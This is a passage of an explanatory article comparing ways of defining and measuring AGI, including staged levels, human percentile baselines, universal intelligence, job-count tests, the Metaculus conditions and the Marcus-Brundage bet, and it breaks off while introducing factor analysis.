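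Something like this system existed in 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result that September solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which counts as a discovery under any reading of stage 4. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on research-level mathematics problems than on a test of using a computer. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but most office workers would find the computer test far easier. AI had lagged at routine work before, too. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* put success on simulated customer service below 40% in 2025, when companies were already selling agents.

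But the Navier–Stokes proof was the work of agents, so it doesn't show that AI can be an innovator without being an agent. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is more than three days on one job, which comes close to the strict wording of stage 3. These agents could make discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, while AI was still unreliable at errands that are harder to check. The order of the stages may hold within mathematics but fail across tasks in general.

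The OECD's order conflicts more directly with events. On its knowledge scale, typical tasks include scientific research at level 5 and household chores and helping the elderly at level 4. AI has now produced major research in mathematics, but in 2024 the OECD's experts found that robots could not reliably complete tasks with several steps. They also found a similar mismatch in language models, which could understand problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but could solve only the kinds of problem found at level 1.

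The order of the levels reflects what happened for those AI has already passed, but it is a forecast for the higher ones, and the OECD's experts made different forecasts. The knowledge scale puts the end of hallucination (confidently inventing facts) at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge, which ought to prevent much hallucination, at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the two scales.

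The metacognition scale also shows that "harder" can mean different things. Its example for level 5 is finding a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and e-mailing it to someone. Its example for level 1 is a robot cooking vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and telling the user how long it will take. The scale ranks tasks by how much self-monitoring they require, and the e-mail task may well be harder by that measure, though few engineers would expect to build the cooking robot first.

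### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation, and Axios compared OpenAI's stages to those same driving levels. SAE International, an association of engineers, maintains the driving levels, which run from 0 to 5 and depend on how responsibility is divided between the driver and the car. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road, even while the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within a defined area or set of conditions, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

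A higher level therefore needn't mean better driving. A slow shuttle that runs on one fixed route with nobody at the wheel is at level 4, while a car that can drive on motorways across a continent is at level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. Companies can also skip levels, as Waymo did when it went to driverless taxis without first selling cars at level 3.

OpenAI's stages and DeepMind's performance levels rank what a system can do. The counterpart to SAE's driving-automation levels is the separate autonomy scale in *Levels of AGI*, which divides work between a person and a system. Axios remarked that neither company's five levels refer to AI acting on its own initiative, but it didn't mention the autonomy scale. OpenAI's "agents" and "organizations" stages come closest to that scale because both describe work that people hand over. Unlike SAE's levels, they don't specify whether a person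 must keep watching or who steps in when something goes wrong.

That omission makes the stages harder to apply. It is clear whether a driver is allowed to look away, but Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI itself. SAE's level 4 also comes with a statement of where and when the car can drive itself. If OpenAI specified the kinds of work in which a system had reached each stage, it could call the system an innovator in mathematics and a supervised agent in office work. The stages would no longer have to come in a fixed order, but OpenAI would have to give up the single number for the whole system.

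## Percentiles of human skill, and which humans are compared

A percentile is the share of a group of people that a system outperforms on the same task. With a percentile, no judge has to interpret a phrase like "human-level", but the result depends on who is in the group as well as on the system.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults play chess, and a chess program beats all 900 non-players and 40 of the players. The program is at the 94th percentile of all adults but only the 40th percentile of players. Morris and colleagues count only people who have the skill, so on their scale the program falls short of Competent, which requires the 50th percentile. If they counted all adults, the same program would be rated Expert, which requires the 90th.

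More generally, let *k* be the share of adults who have a skill. If a system outperforms everyone who lacks the skill and a share *p* of those who have it, its percentile among all adults is

(1 − *k*) + *kp*.

In the chess example this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The rarer the skill, the less *p* matters. If only 1% of adults have the skill, a system that loses to all of them is still at the 99th percentile of adults.

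Counting only skilled people avoids this problem, but then testers have to decide who is skilled. Literacy and fluency are a reasonable test for English writing, but chess has no obvious cutoff. Perhaps the 40 players the program beat learned the rules as children and have hardly played since. If testers count only the other 60 as chess players, the program drops from the 40th percentile to zero.

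### Skilled adults, educated adults or everyone

Morris and colleagues in effect use a different comparison group for each task, such as chess players for chess, fluent writers for essays and, presumably, lawyers for contracts. A Competent AGI has to reach the median of the relevant group on most tasks, so it must be roughly as good as a typical lawyer at law, a typical translator at translation, and so on, which no single person is.

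Level 1 ("Emerging") is defined by comparison with an unskilled human and level 2 by comparison with skilled adults, so level 1 covers a wide range of ability on some tasks and very little on others. In radiology, it covers everything between a person who has never read a scan and the median radiologist, who has years of training. Almost every adult can follow a conversation, so for that task there are hardly any unskilled people to compare with.

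Burnell and colleagues would give every task to the same people, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They require the schooling because many real situations call for knowledge that people develop fully only as adults, usually with the help of formal education. This requirement makes a given percentile somewhat harder to reach. If 20% of adults lack the schooling, and a system outperforms all of them and half of the rest, it is at the 60th percentile of all adults but the 50th of the sample.

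A general sample of people suits tasks that nearly everybody attempts in daily life, such as paying attention or remembering a conversation, but suits specialist tasks much less well. Burnell and colleagues include legal and medical knowledge under memory, and few people in their sample would be lawyers or doctors, so a system could score a high percentile on legal or medical questions while knowing less than any professional.

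Hendrycks and colleagues base their AGI score on a "well-educated adult" instead of a percentile. They want abilities that such people frequently have, and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all of them. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but probably few could answer all three, so a long enough list of such questions starts to require the combined knowledge that Hendrycks and colleagues meant to exclude.

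### Rank without distance

A percentile is a rank, so it doesn't show how large the gaps in performance are. The winner of a race ranks first whether the margin was a hundredth of a second or a minute. On the usual IQ scale, the 50th percentile is a score of 100, the 90th is about 119, the 99th about 135 and the 99.9th about 146. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 90th therefore takes about 19 points, while moving less than one percentile, from the 99th to the 99.9th, takes about 11. Even IQ points are not true distances, since test makers choose the scale so that scores follow a bell curve.

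Percentiles of human skill also can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that no human could ever beat are both at the 100th percentile.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale that spreads out the upper part of the range. They define the difficulty of a test question as −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that could answer it and *B* is the base of the logarithm. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and one that one person in 1,000 can answer has difficulty 3. They do this separately for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and find that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other areas.

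Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues had a language model estimate *p*. The model started from the results of groups that had taken a test, such as pupils in the OECD's PISA study, and adjusted for differences in age, schooling, language and health. Romero and colleagues checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version's errors were small. But everyone in that check had taken a test, and the estimates for the billions of people who never take one depend on whatever the model has learned about them.

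Percentiles work badly on tasks where nearly everyone succeeds. Suppose 97 out of 100 adults can tell which of two cars in a photograph is actually larger, allowing for perspective. A system that gets this right outperforms only the other three, which puts it at the 3rd percentile, and it can never reach the 50th. If testers count each tie as half a win, a correct answer scores 3 + 97 ÷ 2 = 51.5, just above the 50th percentile, and a wrong answer, which ties with three people, scores 1.5. A simple pass mark is more useful for a task like this.

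Burnell and colleagues want a mixture of tasks, some easy for people and some at the limits of human ability. The mixture would spread out people's scores and make percentiles meaningful again. But a system could then make up for failures on the easy tasks with successes on the hard ones, unless testers reported scores on the two kinds of task separately.

### Beating everyone in a sample

Morris and colleagues define "Superhuman" as outperforming 100% of humans, but testers can compare a system with only a sample of them. Suppose a system is at the 99.9th percentile of the world's adults, so that one in 1,000, or more than five million people, could beat it. It has a 0.999 chance of outperforming each person drawn at random, and a 0.999*ⁿ* chance of outperforming all *n* people in a sample. That is about 90% for 100 people and about 37% for 1,000, so the system would usually look superhuman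 in a study of 100 people but usually not in a study of 1,000.

| People in the sample | Chance that a system at the 99.9th percentile beats them all | Lowest true percentile with a 5% chance of beating them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 97th |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7th |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.97th |

The last column shows that a system below the 99th percentile, the standard for Exceptional, could still beat all 100 people in a sample. At the 97th percentile the chance is about 5%, so beating all 100 doesn't firmly establish that a system is at the 99th. By the same 5% criterion, that would require beating everyone in a sample of about 300. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their faculties would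 need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability.

Chess has a recognized world champion, so IBM could compare Deep Blue with the best human player by arranging a match against Garry Kasparov. For most cognitive tasks, such as comforting a friend or planning a project, nobody knows who the best person in the world is.

### The quality of human baselines

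A human baseline is the set of human results that testers compare a system with. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found widespread faults in the baselines used in AI evaluation. Researchers often tested few people or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and reported no margin of error.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, worked out where the human scores in SuperGLUE came from. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks, now outdated as a test of AI. Specialised systems had overtaken people on six of them. The systems answered every question, but on most tasks people answered only a random selection, in the worst case 100 questions, or 3% of the test set.

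These human scores often came from a group's majority vote rather than from individuals. For six of the tasks, the organisers put workers through a short training round, kept only those who scored at or above the median, and took a majority vote of five workers on each question. If five people are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. On another task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% was an average of individual results. A system that scored 85% on this task and on one of the six might therefore be above the human baseline on the first and below it on the second, even if individual people did equally well at both.

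On two SuperGLUE tasks the human score was 100%, which no system can exceed. Declerck and colleagues also found wrong or ambiguous answers in the answer keys. These flaws lower people's scores more than systems' scores, because a system can learn accidental patterns in the training examples that predict the official answer. None of these baselines gives a percentile, because an average or a majority vote doesn't show how individual scores were spread.

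In small samples, a single person can change the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports hiring five people to answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. One scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. The researchers reasonably left that person out, since they were studying how people supervise a model that knows more than they do. In a baseline for AGI, though, this exclusion would matter a great deal. A system that scored 70% could beat all four remaining people, but with the fifth included it would be at the 80th percentile at best.

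Some newer baselines are much larger. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes one with 424 people, who answered an average of 18 questions each in a little under an hour. The researchers reviewed submissions by hand and used attention checks to exclude careless participants. But they recruited only fact-checkers from a pool of people with experience of evaluating AI, so the sample isn't representative of adults.

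Better reporting would at least show readers which people a claim refers to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people were tested, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) also recommends training participants and controlling for attention and fatigue.

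### Tools, effort and pay

The 424 fact-checkers could use the internet and AI tools but weren't allowed to rely on AI alone, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from doing so. Scores collected this way partly measure the AI that people consulted, and they will rise as that AI improves even if the people's own skills don't.

Morris and colleagues think that whether the people in a comparison should have tools may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system. They also point out that some tools defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can look up historical events online, for example, the test measures searching rather than memory.

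"Human level" also changes as people's tools improve. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An AGI benchmark could likewise limit people to the tools of a particular year, but a comparison with the office workers of 2010 would become less useful to employers over time.

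People's scores also depend on how hard they try. Declerck and colleagues found hourly pay in SuperGLUE ranging from $3.60 to $23.75, with no rate reported for some tasks. They suspect that low pay partly explains the systems' large lead on the $3.60 task. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pay. Time pressure may also matter. In SQuAD, a reading test, the organisers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes.

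How much effort testers should encourage depends on the purpose of the comparison. If they want to measure what people are able to do, they should pay participants well and exclude anyone who isn't paying attention. But they should include some tired and bored people if they want to know whether a system would do a job better than the people who do it now, since some of those workers are tired and bored too.

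### Legg's "minimal AGI"

In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" without using percentiles, as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. A system below this bar would fail at things we expect of people, and many people would fail to meet a much higher one.

Legg uses "full AGI" to mean AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. The Decoder reports that he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

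In the first phase of Legg's test, the system takes a battery of perhaps thousands of tasks for which testers know typical human performance, and it must not fail any of them. In the second, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team can examine the system's inner workings. If they find such a task, the system isn't AGI. If they don't, Legg would accept that it is AGI for most practical purposes. At the end of 2025, Legg thought AI would fail the test, citing trouble with learning new skills over a long period and with visual reasoning, such as judging the relative size of two cars in a scene or counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram.

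This is much stricter than the rule in "Levels of AGI", which Legg co-wrote and which requires success on most tasks. It may be too strict for people to pass. Suppose 99% of adults can do each of 1,000 tasks. If failures were independent, the chance that a given adult could do all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. People who fail at one task are more likely to fail at others, so more adults than that would pass, but the typical adult would probably still fail at least one. Few people would pass if a team spent two months searching for their weaknesses. Legg could allow a small number of failures, but would then have to specify how many, which "Levels of AGI" does not do.

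### One person or an aggregate of experts

Because no individual has mastered everything, Chen and colleagues don't require a machine to match the best expert in every field. According to Johnson, Chen thinks the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Chen and colleagues' second tier of evidence requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. They say the leading models have reached this tier, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The third tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

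Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the aggregate, saying that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". For economic questions, however, the aggregate is the right comparison. A company considering automation will compare a system with an accountant for the accounts and with a translator for the translations, and it won't care that no employee could do both.

The critics of Chen and colleagues mostly have a different complaint. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find models unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and cite medical studies in which models with high scores became unstable after small changes to the data. They don't ask a system to match every expert. Similarly, a commenter at Daily Nous thinks that a language model's errors are unpredictable compared with those of a philosophy professor, who can tell you roughly which of their own answers are likely to be wrong.

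More evidence of expert performance doesn't resolve this complaint. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result arguably takes AI into the third tier, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a new job over several months. It was also the work of about 10,000 agents, and comparing them with one human is unfair if it is unfair to compare one machine with all human experts together.

No one excels at everything, which is a good reason not to require a system to beat the best person at every task, but a weaker reason to excuse a system that fails at things most people can do. Chen and colleagues could reply that individuals have such gaps too. Another Daily Nous commenter, David Duffy, compares the weaknesses of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doesn't think that people with these conditions lack general intelligence. On this view, a system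 would only need to match a single generally intelligent person across all tasks, and that person could be far from typical. This standard is much lower than Legg's, and a system could meet it while being unable to learn most jobs.

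## Which tasks count, and how many are "most"?

A rule about "most tasks" needs a list of tasks and a way to count them. Suppose a system passes 8 of 10 tasks, or 80%. If testers split each of the two failed tasks into five smaller ones, and the system fails all of those, it passes 8 of 18, or 44%. If they instead split each of the eight passed tasks into five, and the system passes all of those, it passes 40 of 42, or 95%. Testers can bring the system's share as close to 0% or 100% as they like by splitting the failed or passed tasks finely enough.

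Nothing about the tasks themselves determines how finely to divide them. Translation could count as one task, or translating from each language into each other language could count as a separate task. With about 7,000 living languages, the second count gives roughly 49 million tasks, and adding all of mathematics would hardly change the total.

"Most" is vague too. In ordinary use it means anything over half, but Morris and colleagues expect the share for AGI to be very high. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. Read literally, this would include a system that beats 51% of experts on 51% of tasks and is useless at the rest. Choosing a sensible share requires choosing the list of tasks first, because 90% of a coarse list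 might be 60% of a finer one.

### Weighting every possible environment

One way to avoid choosing a list is to include everything. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote "Levels of AGI", and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Instead of tasks they use environments. An environment receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a video game does. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

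Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ).

Here *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total reward capped at 1, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a million times as much as one with a complexity of 30 bits.

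Some such weighting is unavoidable because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, there are infinitely many environments, and nobody can take an average over infinitely many things that all count equally. The formula also prevents a tester from changing the total by splitting a task, since every version of every task is already in *E* with its own weight.

But nobody can compute the score. To be sure of *K*(μ), one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of an optimally intelligent agent, is also uncomputable and serves mainly as a theoretical ideal. A practical test would have to run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results.

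The formula also requires a choice of computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Changing the machine alters *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, which matters little for very long programs but can greatly change these weights. If the reference machine had a one-bit instruction that meant "play chess", chess would have a weight of ½, at least as much as all other environments together. A program that won every game of chess but could do nothing else would then get at least half of the maximum score.

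*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this problem and adds another. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits, which is about as much information as 12 typed characters. Most tasks that people care about, such as advising a client or calming a child, presumably need far longer programs to describe and would barely affect the score. Universal intelligence is a good way to define generality without reference to people, but most people define AGI by comparison with humans, and for that purpose it gives too much weight to simple environments.

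### Counting jobs or domains

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a more practical list in 2005, made up of ordinary human jobs. His employment test measures progress toward human-level AI by the share of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. The AGI Society includes the test among the field's proposals for testing AGI.

Jobs have the advantage that governments already list them and count the people in them. Counting workers rather than occupations also keeps the result from depending on how finely occupations are divided. Suppose a country has 100 occupations, one worker in five is a driver, and machines can drive but do nothing else. The machines can do 1% of the occupations but 20% of the jobs. If statisticians split drivers into five occupations, the machines can do 5 of 104 occupations, or nearly 5%, but still 20% of the jobs.

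It has other drawbacks. If machines replaced all drivers, driving would drop out of the workforce statistics and the machines' score would fall to zero, unless testers kept using the jobs of a fixed year. Many jobs also involve physical work, which software can't do without a robot. And a collection of specialized machines could do every job without any one of them being general. Nilsson hoped to avoid this, and argued for building systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each.

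A job also combines many tasks, so the test needs a threshold for how much of a job a machine must do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that staff at their research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged it by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A system that could do about two-thirds of the work in every job might be extremely useful to an employer, but it would score zero on a test that counted only the jobs it could do in full.

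Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality counts domains rather than individual tasks: one at G.2, several at G.3, most at G.4 and all at G.5. Splitting a task into smaller ones doesn't change a system's level as long as they stay in the same domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2, because navigating, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules all belong to driving.

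A system's level then depends on how the domains are counted. If there are ten, G.3 covers two to five, G.4 six to nine, and G.5 all ten. A system that has mastered language and four other domains is at G.3, but if someone divides language into reading, writing and conversation, the same system has mastered seven of twelve and is at G.4. The bands are also wide. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, although Claude could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat. The scale is still useful for their purpose, which is deciding whether rules for a system should cover one sector or many, because that decision rarely depends on an exact count.

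### A list that keeps growing

Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. A system would have to pass most of the full set, which would include the added tasks.

This makes it hard for developers to train for the test, but the result depends on how testers choose the new tasks. Suppose a system passes 90 tasks out of 100, and testers looking for weaknesses add 20 tasks that it fails. The share it passes drops to 75%, although the system is no worse. If testers added tasks at random from some wider collection, the share would estimate how much of that collection the system can do. Passing 90 of 100 random tasks would put the true figure at around 83% to 94%, and passing 900 of 1,000 would narrow it to about 88% to 92%. But drawing at random requires a description of the whole collection, and the lack of such a description is the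 reason for having a living benchmark.

A benchmark could include some tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, to find out what a system can't do, and others chosen at random, to estimate the share of tasks it can do. It would need to report the two sets of results separately.

A test that keeps gaining tasks would never give a final answer. A system might count as a Competent AGI in March but not in September, after testers had added tasks. Dated editions would help, because people could then say that a system reached the level on the 2027 edition. That is enough for tracking progress, but a contract or a bet has to be settled at some point, so people who need a definite answer usually write a short list of tasks and don't change it.

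### The Metaculus questions

The best-known short lists come from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions come with rules for deciding the outcome. In January 2020 a user posting as Anthony (2020) asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single system must meet four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* quotes as tasks "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

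By February 2026, Mollick considered three of them met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Condition for "weakly general" AI | Mollick's view in February 2026 | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former contest for chatbots | Met by GPT-4.5 | The judges may not have been demanding enough |
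| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where people also score at least 90% | Met by GPT-3 | GPT-3 can't meet the other conditions |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Met by GPT-4 | The training data may include more exams |
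| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the screen and with standard controls, after less than 100 hours of play | Not met | None |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs knowledge of the world to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy.

Mollick's three successes come from three different models, but the rules require one unified system rather than a collection of parts that each specialise in one condition. This probably matters less now that newer models are better than all three, but someone still has to show one system meeting every condition. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem. Companies train language models on much of the public internet, where old exams are easy to find, so a strict judge could disqualify a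 model that gets every question right.

People also disagree about the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that it would be the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. GPT-4.5 did very well in the San Diego experiment, but the conversations lasted only five minutes and most judges were not experts in exposing chatbots. If the condition requires well-informed judges who set traps, that result doesn't meet it.

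Success at the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is at least easy to judge. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC Prize suggest that it may be within reach, although *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precise timing. Players have published complete guides to the game, so a model could now succeed partly by remembering them. Success would therefore be weaker evidence of learning than it seemed in 2020.

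A companion question asks about the first "general" AI system and has harder conditions:

- It must pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it.
- When given suitable robotic parts and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car or something equivalent.
- It must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects.
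- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

Leading models passed 90% on average on MMLU in 2024. The requirement of at least 75% in every subject is harder to judge, because errors in the answer key, like those in SuperGLUE, can keep even a perfect system below 75% in a subject. The question was still open in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and forecasters' estimate was September 2032.

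The question could close without any public test. Its rules, as reproduced on the prediction market Manifold, give three ways to settle it: a demonstration of all the conditions, a credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The remarks about an "AGI era" in September 2026 would not count as such a statement, because they didn't mention these conditions.

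A system could also meet every condition and still not be general. Solving exam questions, writing short programs, chatting for two hours and building a model car leave out most of what people do at work, including learning a job. Traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it is. The market's creator will decide by judging whether the system that settles the Metaculus question deserves to be called AGI. The market uses play money and had only about seven traders, so it is weak evidence, but the doubt is reasonable. The conditions seemed to imply broad ability when forecasters first read them because people who can do these things can usually do much else, and it is less safe to assume the same of machines.

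### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on a longer and much harder list of tasks. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists and removed any that need a robot. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the outcome.

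They say four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The tasks below appear to be in that order.

| Task, in shortened form | Human standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Open; no set number of films |
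| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Open; "reliably" has no figure |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Open; an amendment requires *New York Times* quality |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Open; Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is close, but on small puzzle games |
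| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Open |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert user | Expert | Open; AI has translated far longer programs, but from existing code |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient people | Open; depends on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Most proficient people | Open; depends on the judges' taste |
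| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Most proficient people | Open; the Navier–Stokes result is a candidate |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient people | Open; now requires 20 successes on 20 papers |

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result five days later. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel caliber, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and which system gets the credit. As AGI Society points out, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Astra's step is close to the last task on the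 list, but that task calls for 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics, and Astra converted one.

The mathematics task has already changed. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, which might depend on hundreds of pages of earlier work that nobody had converted. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the bettors limited it to proofs that use only results already in computer libraries, or that require further reading only up to a page limit to be announced.

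The judges can also count a task that no company has built a system for, as long as they believe that one could. Marcus and Brundage ask what is feasible at modest cost, which they suggest setting at $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Counting such tasks is fair to AI, but a disagreement about what is possible could then decide the bet.

Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But on a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030.

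The list is too hard in one respect and too easy in another. Passing requires eight tasks, so a system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four that are beyond nearly everyone. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and accuses Marcus, who had helped to develop the AGI score, of shifting the debate to them. That accusation is weak, since Marcus and Brundage published their list ten months before the AGI score appeared. But the tasks do go far beyond the abilities of the well-educated adult in the AGI score's definition, and few people, if any, could do eight of them. Failing the test would therefore not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

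But the rule lets a system fail any two tasks, including the film and the novel. A machine that can't follow a story could therefore pass, even though people can typically follow one. Morris and colleagues made a similar point about five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022. They wrote that failing some of the tasks may indicate that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all is enough.

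The count also depends on how Marcus and Brundage divided the list. Understanding films and understanding novels are separate tasks, but writing fiction and non-fiction books is a single task. Suppose a system can do everything except write prize-worthy books and screenplays. It would pass eight of the ten tasks, and Brundage would win. If the list had instead combined films with novels and separated fiction from non-fiction, the same system would pass only seven of ten, and Marcus would win.

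Metaculus and the two bettors, Marcus and Brundage, all tried to stop narrow systems from passing. The Metaculus rules require a unified system. Marcus and Brundage exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, because people also prepare before they write a screenplay. They also let the judges rule on how general a successful system is. Such clauses make a short list harder to pass with specialised tricks, but somebody then has to judge generality directly, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. The terms of the bet don't specify whether a ruling that the winning system isn't very general would change who pays.

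## AGI as coverage of human cognitive abilities: the Cattell-Horn-Carroll score

Marcus and Brundage chose their ten tasks by judgement, as did the Metaculus user who wrote the four conditions for weakly general AI, so a critic can ask why they chose those tasks and not others. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better answer than most, because they take their tasks mainly from psychology. Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people mental tests and working out which abilities the tests have in common. An AI system earns points towards its AGI score for each of these abilities it has, up to 100%.

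### How psychologists group mental abilities

The *g* factor is based on Charles Spearman's 1904 discovery that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, even when the tests look nothing alike. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found the same pattern in all of them, including studies by psychologists who said they had found no general ability.

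Some tests go together more closely than others. Suppose a large group of people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, rotating shapes in the mind and folding paper in the mind. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.72, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and so do the two spatial tests. But each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.36. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved influences, or factors, that would produce such a pattern. In this case a simple model is enough:

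score = 0.6*g* + 0.6*b* + *e*

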